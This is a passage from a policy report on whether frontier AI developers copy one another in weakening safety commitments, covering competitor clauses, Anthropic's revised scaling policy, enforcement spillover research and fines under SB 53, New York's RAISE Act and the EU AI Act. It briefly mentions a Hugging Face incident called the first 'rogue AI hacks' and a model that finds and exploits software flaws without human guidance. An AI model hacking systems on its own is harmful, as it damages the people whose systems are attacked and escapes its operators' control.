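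If the same holds for AI, a developer would be least likely to keep a safety accord if a government pressed it into signing and then stopped monitoring it. A developer that had already broken several pledges would also be less likely to keep a new one than a developer with a good record.

### How AI developers compare

The leading AI developers are a much smaller group than the chemical association's roughly 180 members. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, so each can keep track of the other five. But having few members helped the nuclear industry partly because those members rarely competed for customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, which raises g, the gain from breaking a rule, and makes it hard to imagine Google's engineers inspecting OpenAI's unreleased models.

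Shared reputation is probably weaker in AI too. Nash notes that the industries with environmental codes mostly sell to other manufacturers, and the public tends to see such companies as a single group. In contrast, millions of people use ChatGPT or Gemini and can tell their makers apart. A disaster caused by one developer's model could still turn the public against all of them, as Bhopal did with chemical companies. But King and Lenox warn that an industry that fears for its reputation can try to change public perception instead of reducing the danger.

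The accord requires more inspection than early Responsible Care did, because an outside auditor has to check each company's controls. These audits could resemble INPO's inspections or the chemical industry's certificates, depending on what the auditors can examine. INPO's inspectors watch people run the reactor. Auditors would learn far more by attacking a developer's safeguards themselves than by reading a description of them.

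Expulsion would be hard to use because nobody has announced a procedure for removing a signatory from the accord, and a developer that left could go on selling its models. The distributors' example suggests that business partners could make expulsion damaging to a developer. Nvidia, a signatory that supplies chips to other signatories, has some of the power over them that chemical manufacturers had over distributors, but none of the accord's four points involves using that power.

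California's attorney general can enforce the frameworks that developers publish, so a regulator backs part of what they have promised. The accord's audits have no such backing. Its auditors report to a committee of the developer's own board, whereas INPO could take a bad assessment to officials with the power to close the plant.

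## Have AI developers followed one another in weakening commitments?

AI developers' safety frameworks offer a fairly direct way to test whether developers follow one another in weakening commitments. Each version is dated and public, so anyone can see who loosened a rule first and who did so later. Disputed releases such as GPT-5.3-Codex are harder to compare because OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the company departed from its commitments.

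### The order of the changes

The table lists the main changes at five American developers up to July 2026, including those that made a framework stricter. The dates for Anthropic come from the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and those for Google come from Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The other dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

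| Date | Developer | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes the first framework, with a promise to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Publishes its first framework |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Allows six months of improvements to a model between full tests, up from three, and widens its competitor clause |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Publishes a second version, which contains a competitor clause |
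| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stops requiring its current security standard to stop theft by sophisticated insiders |
| August 2025 | xAI | Publishes a full framework with some numerical limits |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Explains its risk assessments in more detail |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | Adds that it may still pause in cases its competitor clauses don't cover |
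| 7 April 2026 | Meta | Publishes a new framework, which covers loss of control over AI |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Adds a lower tier of risks and stronger security, but narrows the rule on when to reassess a model |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance |

Anthropic changed its framework more often than the others, and it began loosening its rules six months before OpenAI published its second version. It usually gave technical reasons. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic said the three-month rule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That may well be true, and it has nothing to do with what a rival did. But the change also saved Anthropic work, so an outsider can't easily tell whether this was the real reason or an excuse.

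### Competitor clauses

The idea that a developer might lower its safeguards if rivals raced ahead was already present when METR proposed the frameworks in 2023. METR suggested that companies write in some flexibility, so that careful developers would not slow down while careless ones rushed forward. Any similarity between two companies' clauses could therefore come from METR's advice.

However, the clauses have become easier to trigger. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, trace the changes to Anthropic's clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without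 equivalent safeguards, so an ordinary rival could trigger it. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and it would urge the US government to act.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risk that other companies' models already create. According to the Future of Life Institute, the adjustment must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other companies' and explain why it thinks they are. If OpenAI follows these conditions, rivals will at least learn of any adjustment. Its safeguards would also remain more protective than those of the least careful developer, though they could still become much weaker.

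Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) argues that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". So when Google decides whether the remaining risk of releasing a model is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers have protected them. Google reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. Google may also judge its security against theft adequate if it matches the security of comparable models.

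Meta's 2026 framework has a looser clause, under which Meta may re-evaluate its safeguards as "industry practices evolve". xAI could avoid its commitments on different grounds, because its framework allows for the possibility that a model's benefits outweigh the risks found in testing, and doesn't name anyone who must decide whether they do.

Under such a clause, one developer's lapse could lead directly to weaker safeguards at another. The clause would let Dunmore lower its safeguards after Larkspur does and still keep its word. Otherwise, Dunmore could follow Larkspur only by breaking its own promise, which its executives might hesitate to do for the sake of their reputation or conscience. In the compliance condition, the clause removes most of S, the loss from a sanction, and n, the weight executives give to the norm, before any developer has broken a promise.

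### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the company's best-known promise, which was to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next danger level.

The new version also moved some demanding safeguards from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard intended to stop governments with large resources from stealing a model. Anthropic also dropped its promise that once a model could do all the work of a junior AI researcher, the company would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, including the filters that block help with chemical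 and biological weapons.

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, in which everyone is better off if all hold back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

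By this account, Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected that others would not match it, rather than in response to a rival's breach. This is close to Gan's race model, in which a pledge fails before anyone has broken it. Anthropic's argument also depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front of AI development. That belief is convenient for Anthropic and hard for outsiders to test.

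Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with an appendix that sets out what it will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
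| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction in risk, delaying its own models if necessary |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

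None of these covers the situation Anthropic was worried about, a close race in which at least one developer has weak safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It also warns that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy started from strict future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two developers, Larkspur and Dunmore, both had the old kind of rule. Each would begin with strict tests and keep them until it saw the other weaken its own. Under the new kind, each would begin with lighter tests and wait for the other to adopt stricter ones. Their opening moves would determine what they did later, as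 with the copiers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race model.

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security and other safeguards that it describes as ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them and to try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to reach it. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the overall danger from its models and why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. Outsiders review some of these reports.

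Anthropic can still decide to go ahead partly because rivals' models are already dangerous, but the report must then compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in how Anthropic runs, must both approve the report.

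Anthropic has since moved slightly back towards its old position. In April 2026 it added that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it says that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It described the April change as mostly a clarification. A promise to consider pausing is weak, but a company that wanted to rule out pausing would have had no reason to add it.

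### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, has defended it mainly as a way to correct bad design. Under the old policy, declaring a model dangerous would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Some of the safeguards were also out of reach. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky says no company can currently reach the highest RAND security level, Level 5. He also argues that developers know too little to choose binding rules wisely this far ahead, and that some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as a chance to catch up.

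Karnofsky accepts that the old policy gave people the impression that Anthropic had made a unilateral promise, and he wishes it hadn't. He also says the policy led Anthropic to build much better protection against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have. That is a point in favour of firm promises, at least where the company can meet them.

Critics reply that the impression was no accident. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi concludes that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant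 only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

Few of the critics want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for promising something it couldn't deliver. Zvi gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly instead of quietly ignoring its rules when they became inconvenient. Some outsiders went further and supported the new policy. The researcher known as davidad argued that by 2026 a slowdown agreed between several countries was no longer plausible, so racing had become the right choice.

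Anthropic revised its policy rather than breaching it. It announced the change openly and had always reserved the right to make one, and neither side here points to a model released in violation of the old text. The critics' best evidence is that employees' statements about the policy went well beyond its text. But whether this was a revision or a breach may matter little to rivals. They learned that the developer with the strongest reputation for caution thought a unilateral pause was a mistake, and they got a carefully written argument for that view.

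Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because releasing a dangerous model will cause much less outcry if the company has published a report admitting the danger than if it has promised not to release such a model. They add that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

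### What other developers did next

In March 2026 Williams and Freund warned that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they would probably notice the change. Zvi was more certain, writing on 1 April that the change would "weaken the willingness of others to incur costs".

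Meta published its new framework six weeks after Anthropic's, and Google published its own ten days after Meta. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index judged that Meta had backslid on its commitment to pause and that Google had in effect voided the pause commitment in earlier versions of its framework. On those facts alone, the warning looks accurate.

Google's case is less clear. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by another member of GovAI, calls the update "a meaningful improvement" because Google now tracks some risks earlier and has raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. Google therefore did more than copy Anthropic's cuts, though it did not add the Risk Reports that Williams and Freund had hoped others would adopt. The overview of Google DeepMind's framework makes its argument about shared protection without mentioning Anthropic's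 February change, but a footnote lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the documents that informed it, so Google was reading them.

Meta's update was also mixed. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks and how a disaster might unfold, but criticises it for not disclosing some thresholds and for giving its board no power over releases.

OpenAI and xAI had not revised their main frameworks by early June. OpenAI may have had little need to, since it had allowed itself to respond to competitors ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. xAI had never made much of a promise to pause.

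### The AI Safety Index

The Index gave the harshest assessment of these changes in July 2026, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause. According to its summary, the reviewers argued that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also attributed this view to the panel.

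The body of the Index attributes the remark to one reviewer, who was speaking only of Anthropic's retreat. It is also unclear what the reviewer meant by "undermined". A loss of public trust in every framework would be damage to legitimacy, whereas contagion would require other developers to have weakened their rules because of the retreat. Anthropic's retreat can't have caused OpenAI's changes, which the same part of the Index criticises, because OpenAI had already made them in April 2025.

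Seven experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They used mostly public documents, along with survey answers from five of the nine companies, and decided how to weight the indicators themselves. The Index averages their grades and does not publish individual grades. This is a reasonable way to collect expert opinion on how good a framework is, but it can't show why a company changed one. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, only about three months after Anthropic's revision.

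The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral. Axios notes that it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several panel members share its concerns. Although reviewers wanted Anthropic to restore its old promise, the panel still gave its weakened safety framework the best grade, a B-. OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

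### Contagion or shared pressure

Anthropic moved first in early 2026, and two competitors published new frameworks within eight weeks. This timing fits contagion, but it fits other explanations at least as well. Meta's framework is about 40 pages long, so Meta probably started drafting it before February. Meta could still have changed the wording on pausing late in the process, which makes it the best candidate for a company that followed Anthropic.

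New laws affected all the developers at the same time. The Future of Life Institute observes that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some apparent weakening may even have come from the law. Google narrowed its rule on when it must reassess a model, for example, and the GovAI commentary on version 3.1 links the procedure containing that rule to Google's regulatory obligations. If developers had simply been copying one another, they might have all responded to the same legal duty in the same way, but Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to satisfy regulators, while Google kept everything in one framework.

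Competition is the other obvious common cause, and Anthropic named it as the reason for its own change. Like any company's explanation, this one might have been given because it sounded better than the real reason. Karnofsky's emphasis on design flaws suggests that Anthropic had at least two reasons, only one of which involved rivals.

The longer record gives more support to the idea that developers influence one another to some extent. Anthropic published the first framework, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones, many of them modelled on it. Governments encouraged this through the Seoul commitments, so not all of it was imitation, but companies clearly borrowed content from one another. Developers that borrowed the structure of Anthropic's framework when it included a promise to pause could also borrow its reasons for dropping that promise.

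Developers also sometimes move together towards restraint. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow down or pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each attached heavy conditions. Developers in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and neither company offered to go first. Both companies would therefore cooperate only if nearly everyone else did. If every developer takes this position, none will slow down or pause unless something outside the group causes them to.

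Shared pressure explains more of the record than contagion does. It accounts for OpenAI's early competitor clause, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise before the situation it feared had arisen, and the cluster of updates before the legal deadlines. Contagion may have contributed, most plausibly at Meta. Public texts aren't enough to determine how much, but dated internal drafts could be if they showed that Meta or Google planned to keep a promise to pause until Anthropic dropped its own.

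### A model that Anthropic held back

A developer that weakens its safety framework doesn't always act less cautiously. In April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. It had found thousands of these flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, and in June it released a successor to the public with safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute.

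This restraint probably didn't come from the new policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from it, although the company's separate document for regulators covers cyberattacks.

This is only one case, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for caution, since a wave of attacks using its model would have damaged its reputation. Restricting one model is also a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development. But a rival watching Anthropic closely that spring would have seen it both weaken a promise and hold back a model, which did not set a simple example to copy.

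### What the revision cost Anthropic

Almost all mainstream coverage presented Anthropic's revision as a retreat from the company's core safety promises, according to Zvi, and many outsiders who follow the company more closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

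Bad publicity is a mild sanction, but other developers can see from it that many people still disapprove of abandoning a promise to pause. An executive at a rival company who was considering the same might now expect a larger S.

The same executive could also conclude, less helpfully, that a company that has not yet made a strong promise can best avoid being accused of breaking one by never making it. Much of the criticism was about a broken promise, and xAI was much less exposed to that criticism because it had promised far less.

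## Penalties and enforcement that could limit the spread

Anthropic's revision brought the company bad press but no legal penalty. Rivals might hesitate more to take a similar step if it could lead to a fine. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal couldn't determine from their data on misreported profits whether punishing one company deters others. Better evidence comes from research on enforcement spillovers, which are changes in compliance among people or companies that were not themselves inspected or punished.

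### Neighbours, tax advisers and paper mills

Austrian households had to pay a television licence fee, and inspectors went door to door to catch those that didn't. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Rincke and Traxler, 2011) examined whether these visits also affected the neighbours. Because inspectors might go where evasion was already rising, the study used differences in inspections caused by snowfall, which kept inspectors away from some places but had no obvious effect on whether people there wanted to pay. For every three households that inspectors caught, one more household started to pay without a visit. Hertie School's *Contagious compliance* describes a later study of more than 500,000 households, in which letters to suspected evaders also led neighbours who got no letter to comply.

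Companies also respond to enforcement against others. In a randomised experiment, the US tax authority visited some employers at risk of not handing over payroll taxes and sent letters to others. An early analysis of 12,172 firms, in Boning, Guyton and colleagues' *Online Appendix to "Heard it through the Grapevine"*, found that 58% of the firms left alone paid something within a quarter, compared with 62% of those sent a letter and 71% of those visited. Boning and colleagues also found that the other clients of a visited firm's tax adviser paid more tax. In the 2018 version of the study, letters had no such effect on other clients, so news of enforcement may spread only when the authority does something more memorable than sending a letter.

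*Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in Uganda where a buyer and a seller had reported different figures for the same trade. After the tax authority sent a letter, the firms corrected 23.8% of these discrepancies, fourteen times the rate without a letter. Sellers made most of the corrections even when only the buyers had received letters, which suggests the firms had talked to each other.

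AI developers could learn about enforcement through shared contacts. If California fined Larkspur for skipping a test, a law firm that advised both Larkspur and Dunmore would probably warn Dunmore within days.

Shimshack and Ward (2005) provide perhaps the closest evidence, because they studied fines on industrial companies. In the year after a state fined an American pulp or paper mill for water pollution, violations across that state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they learned that the regulator was willing to act. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

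However, the mills had permits with numerical limits on pollution, so they could all tell what the offender had done wrong. Other AI developers would learn less from a fine for failing to "sufficiently minimize" a risk unless the regulator explained what would have been sufficient.

### What companies do with news of a penalty

News of a penalty can lead other companies to work on their compliance even if it doesn't frighten them. *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) surveyed 233 American companies in eight industries about severe penalties for breaking environmental law. Only 42% could identify the major case in their own industry that the researchers had in mind, but 89% could recall some action against another company, and 63% said they had done something about their own compliance in response to such news.

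Most of the companies were already complying for other reasons. Thornton and colleagues conclude that the news mainly reassured them that "compliance is not foolish" and reminded them to check their routines. In the compliance condition from the models, this reassurance keeps q (the estimated chance of a sanction) and n (the weight executives give to the norm) from falling after a rival's breach, but doesn't raise either above its starting level. The evidence is self-reported, and managers may describe a fine as a reminder because they don't want to admit that it was a threat.

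*Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005), based on interviews with managers in electroplating and chemicals, suggests that steady inspection over the years mattered far more than any single penalty. Small and medium-sized firms worried about enforcement much more than large ones did. The leading AI developers are very large, so fear of fines may affect them less than it affected the average company in these studies.

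The evidence is more mixed on how much the size of a fine matters. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* found that environmental managers, choosing how to act in hypothetical situations, responded as much to a larger fine as to a more likely one. In Braithwaite and Makkai's study of nursing homes, by contrast, only the chance of detection seemed to matter.

### Persuasion first, with something stronger behind it

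In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate only if a company doesn't cooperate. Their pyramid of options has conversations and advice at the base, where regulators should settle most cases, followed by warnings, fines, criminal charges and, at the top, loss of the company's licence. A regulator that starts with fines loses the goodwill of companies that made honest mistakes, but companies will exploit one that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite think persuasion works best when both sides know that the regulator can go as far as taking away the licence.

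This approach suits disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI may have misread its own muddled rule. A regulator could have explained its reading of the rule to OpenAI, then fined the company if it did the same thing again.

But if the attorney general phones Larkspur about a skipped test and tells nobody else, its rival Dunmore sees a breach go unpunished. The attorney general can stay lenient without giving that impression by publishing what went wrong, what Larkspur has agreed to change and what will happen next time. Persuasion is also a poor way to start when the first breach could cause a disaster.

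A fine in the middle of the pyramid can backfire if it is too small. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres. Six introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late collecting their children. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started treating the extra time as a service they could buy. In the compliance condition, the fine slightly increased S, the loss from a sanction, but reduced n by more.

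That was one small experiment with parents, and a company's lawyers don't usually think of breaking the law as buying a service. A legal penalty also creates a public record of the company's wrongdoing. Still, an executive who compares a fine with the profit from an early launch is treating the fine as a price.

### How large the legal penalties are

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for their most powerful models. A company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2026). The same maximum applies to failing to publish a required document or report a serious incident. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements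 about their compliance, but its exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time could protect some evasions.

California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. This reliance keeps q low in the compliance condition.

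New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar approach. A late amendment cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But the state is also creating an office that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Large developers will pay for the office, which can, after a hearing, fine them $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosures (PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*). Steady contact with one specialist office is closer than an occasional lawsuit to what the electroplating and chemical managers said influenced them. Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

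The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Most of the leading developers signed it, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter sets out what a safety framework must contain, so signatories have less room to write a lenient one. From August 2026, the Act allows the European Commission to fine developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model, which gives the EU severe penalties to use if milder measures fail.

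The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026. The table compares each maximum fine with that figure.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.002% or 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% ($1.5 billion) |

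A company of that size takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Suppose Larkspur has the same revenue and skips its outside tests to release a model six weeks early. It takes in about $5.8 billion in six weeks, so if the early launch raises sales in that period by only 1%, it gains $58 million before costs. A guaranteed fine of $1 million would barely reduce that gain, and the state would have to prove 58 separate violations to cancel it. Under the European maximum, a 4% chance of the full fine would be enough to cancel the gain on average.

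These figures leave out other losses, which may be larger. Larkspur would have to pay lawyers and hand over internal documents, and customers who relied on its promises could use the state's findings in their own lawsuits. For a company that sells to banks and governments, an official finding that it broke a safety law could cost far more than the fine.

### Investigations so far

By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had issued a subpoena over the same incident in August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

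SB 53 may play little part in the California case. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the incident and that State Senator Scott Wiener thinks the state was wrong to settle for a narrow law. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, defined in the law as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

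But Bonta has another source of power over OpenAI. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company signed a binding agreement with the state when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, such as having an internal committee review each model. Because OpenAI needed the state's approval to restructure, California could turn safety promises into a contract. Other governments could do the same when a developer wants their permission for something or when they buy its products.

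On 30 September, the day after six companies signed the White House accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation had begun that summer. Two weeks after confirming it, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands more than 50 pages long for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, 2026, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

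US law bans deceptive business practices, including claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The consultant Markus Brinsa argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026) that words such as "sandboxed" and "monitored" can become testable claims when a company uses them to sell a product. The same law could give the White House accord some force, because a signatory that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face a deception case. It would be harder to show that consumers relied on a footnote in a safety framework, because few of them read such footnotes.

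The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order forbidding further deception, then seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its annual revenue, after the FTC accused it of violating the order. This escalation is much like the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite describe, but the seven years between the order and the penalty are a long time in AI development.

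On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Individuals at other AI companies also received demands, but the agency named only Anthropic, which had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny (Curi, 2026, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). There may be good reasons for the extra attention, but if rivals conclude that a company's politics matter more than its conduct, the investigation will do little to convince them that keeping promises protects them.

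### Why enforcement can reward weaker promises

SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their own rules, which gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose Larkspur's framework promises outside tests before every release, while Dunmore's promises to "consider" outside tests "where appropriate". If both companies release a model without outside tests, California can seek up to $1 million from Larkspur but nothing from Dunmore. Larkspur's lawyers will then recommend Dunmore's wording, and vague commitments, which are legal, will spread instead of violations.

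The law provides some protection against developers weakening their frameworks. A developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which lets critics see the weaker wording but doesn't prevent the company from adopting it.

A maximum fine of $1 million gives a large developer little reason to follow the rules or to look for ways to avoid liability. Raising the fine to the European level would increase both incentives. Larger penalties therefore make more sense alongside minimum requirements for what a framework must contain, as in the EU code. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) similarly argues that disclosure disciplines companies only when lawmakers add enforcement and performance standards.

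Anthropic is a test case because it keeps two sets of rules. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California and other regulators. It said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. The promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, so when Anthropic dropped that promise two months later, the document that California can enforce didn't change.

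This arrangement has a reasonable defence. If every ambitious goal carried legal liability, a careful company would stop publishing ambitious goals. Keeping them in a separate document lets Anthropic aim for safeguards it isn't sure it can achieve. The compliance document also isn't weaker in every respect, since it still covers cyberattacks.

The drawback is that a company can advertise its stronger document but be held in court only to the weaker one. This can cause confusion, as in the dispute over risk tiers, when OpenAI answered a complaint about its California document by pointing to its older framework. A regulator could reduce the confusion by requiring each developer to mark which of its public safety promises are legally enforceable, so that customers and rivals know this before a promise is broken.

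*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader case for letting companies design their own safeguards while the government checks what they say about them. AI changes so fast that detailed requirements could lock in practices that don't work, while waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. One author has since joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, but the report also recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems. The argument for flexibility depends heavily on government checks, because without them SB 53 relies mostly on trusting companies.

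Regulators could preserve much of the flexibility by setting a few minimum duties and leaving the methods open. For instance, they could require an outside test before release without specifying which test. Developers would still compete over how well they tested, but none could release a model six weeks earlier by removing the duty from its framework.

### Commitments that take effect together

SB 53 binds all the large developers at once, but each to a different text. A developer that fears being the only careful one could instead promise to follow a common rule once its rivals are bound by it too. Treaties often work this way. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals.

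A commitment that took effect only once enough companies had signed would remove Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. No company would fall behind by signing early. A company that later broke the commitment would face a penalty, whereas under a competitor clause its breach would release everyone else.

That penalty is essential because, in Gan's race model, each lab gains by speeding up even if the others keep their word, so signing together would not be enough to make them comply. An outside body would also have to decide when the condition was met, whereas Anthropic's appendix leaves Anthropic to judge whether its competitors have contained the risk.

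Deciding how many developers must sign before a rule takes effect is also difficult. If every leading developer must sign, including those in China, a single refusal can block the rule. If only the six signatories of the White House accord must sign, a seventh company can take their customers. A light requirement, such as a week-long outside test, could start with the six because none of them would lose much to a company that stayed out. A pause in development would need almost every developer, so it is the safest commitment for developers to offer, because it is the one they least expect to have to keep.

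## Disclosure and independent audits that could limit the spread

Publicizing breaches can support compliance, because no authority can punish a breach that nobody discovers, and because restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's race model holds in some cases only if rivals find out about departures quickly. But publicly shaming Larkspur in a report for skipping its outside tests also shows Dunmore's executives that developers skip tests.

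### Theft signs in the Petrified Forest

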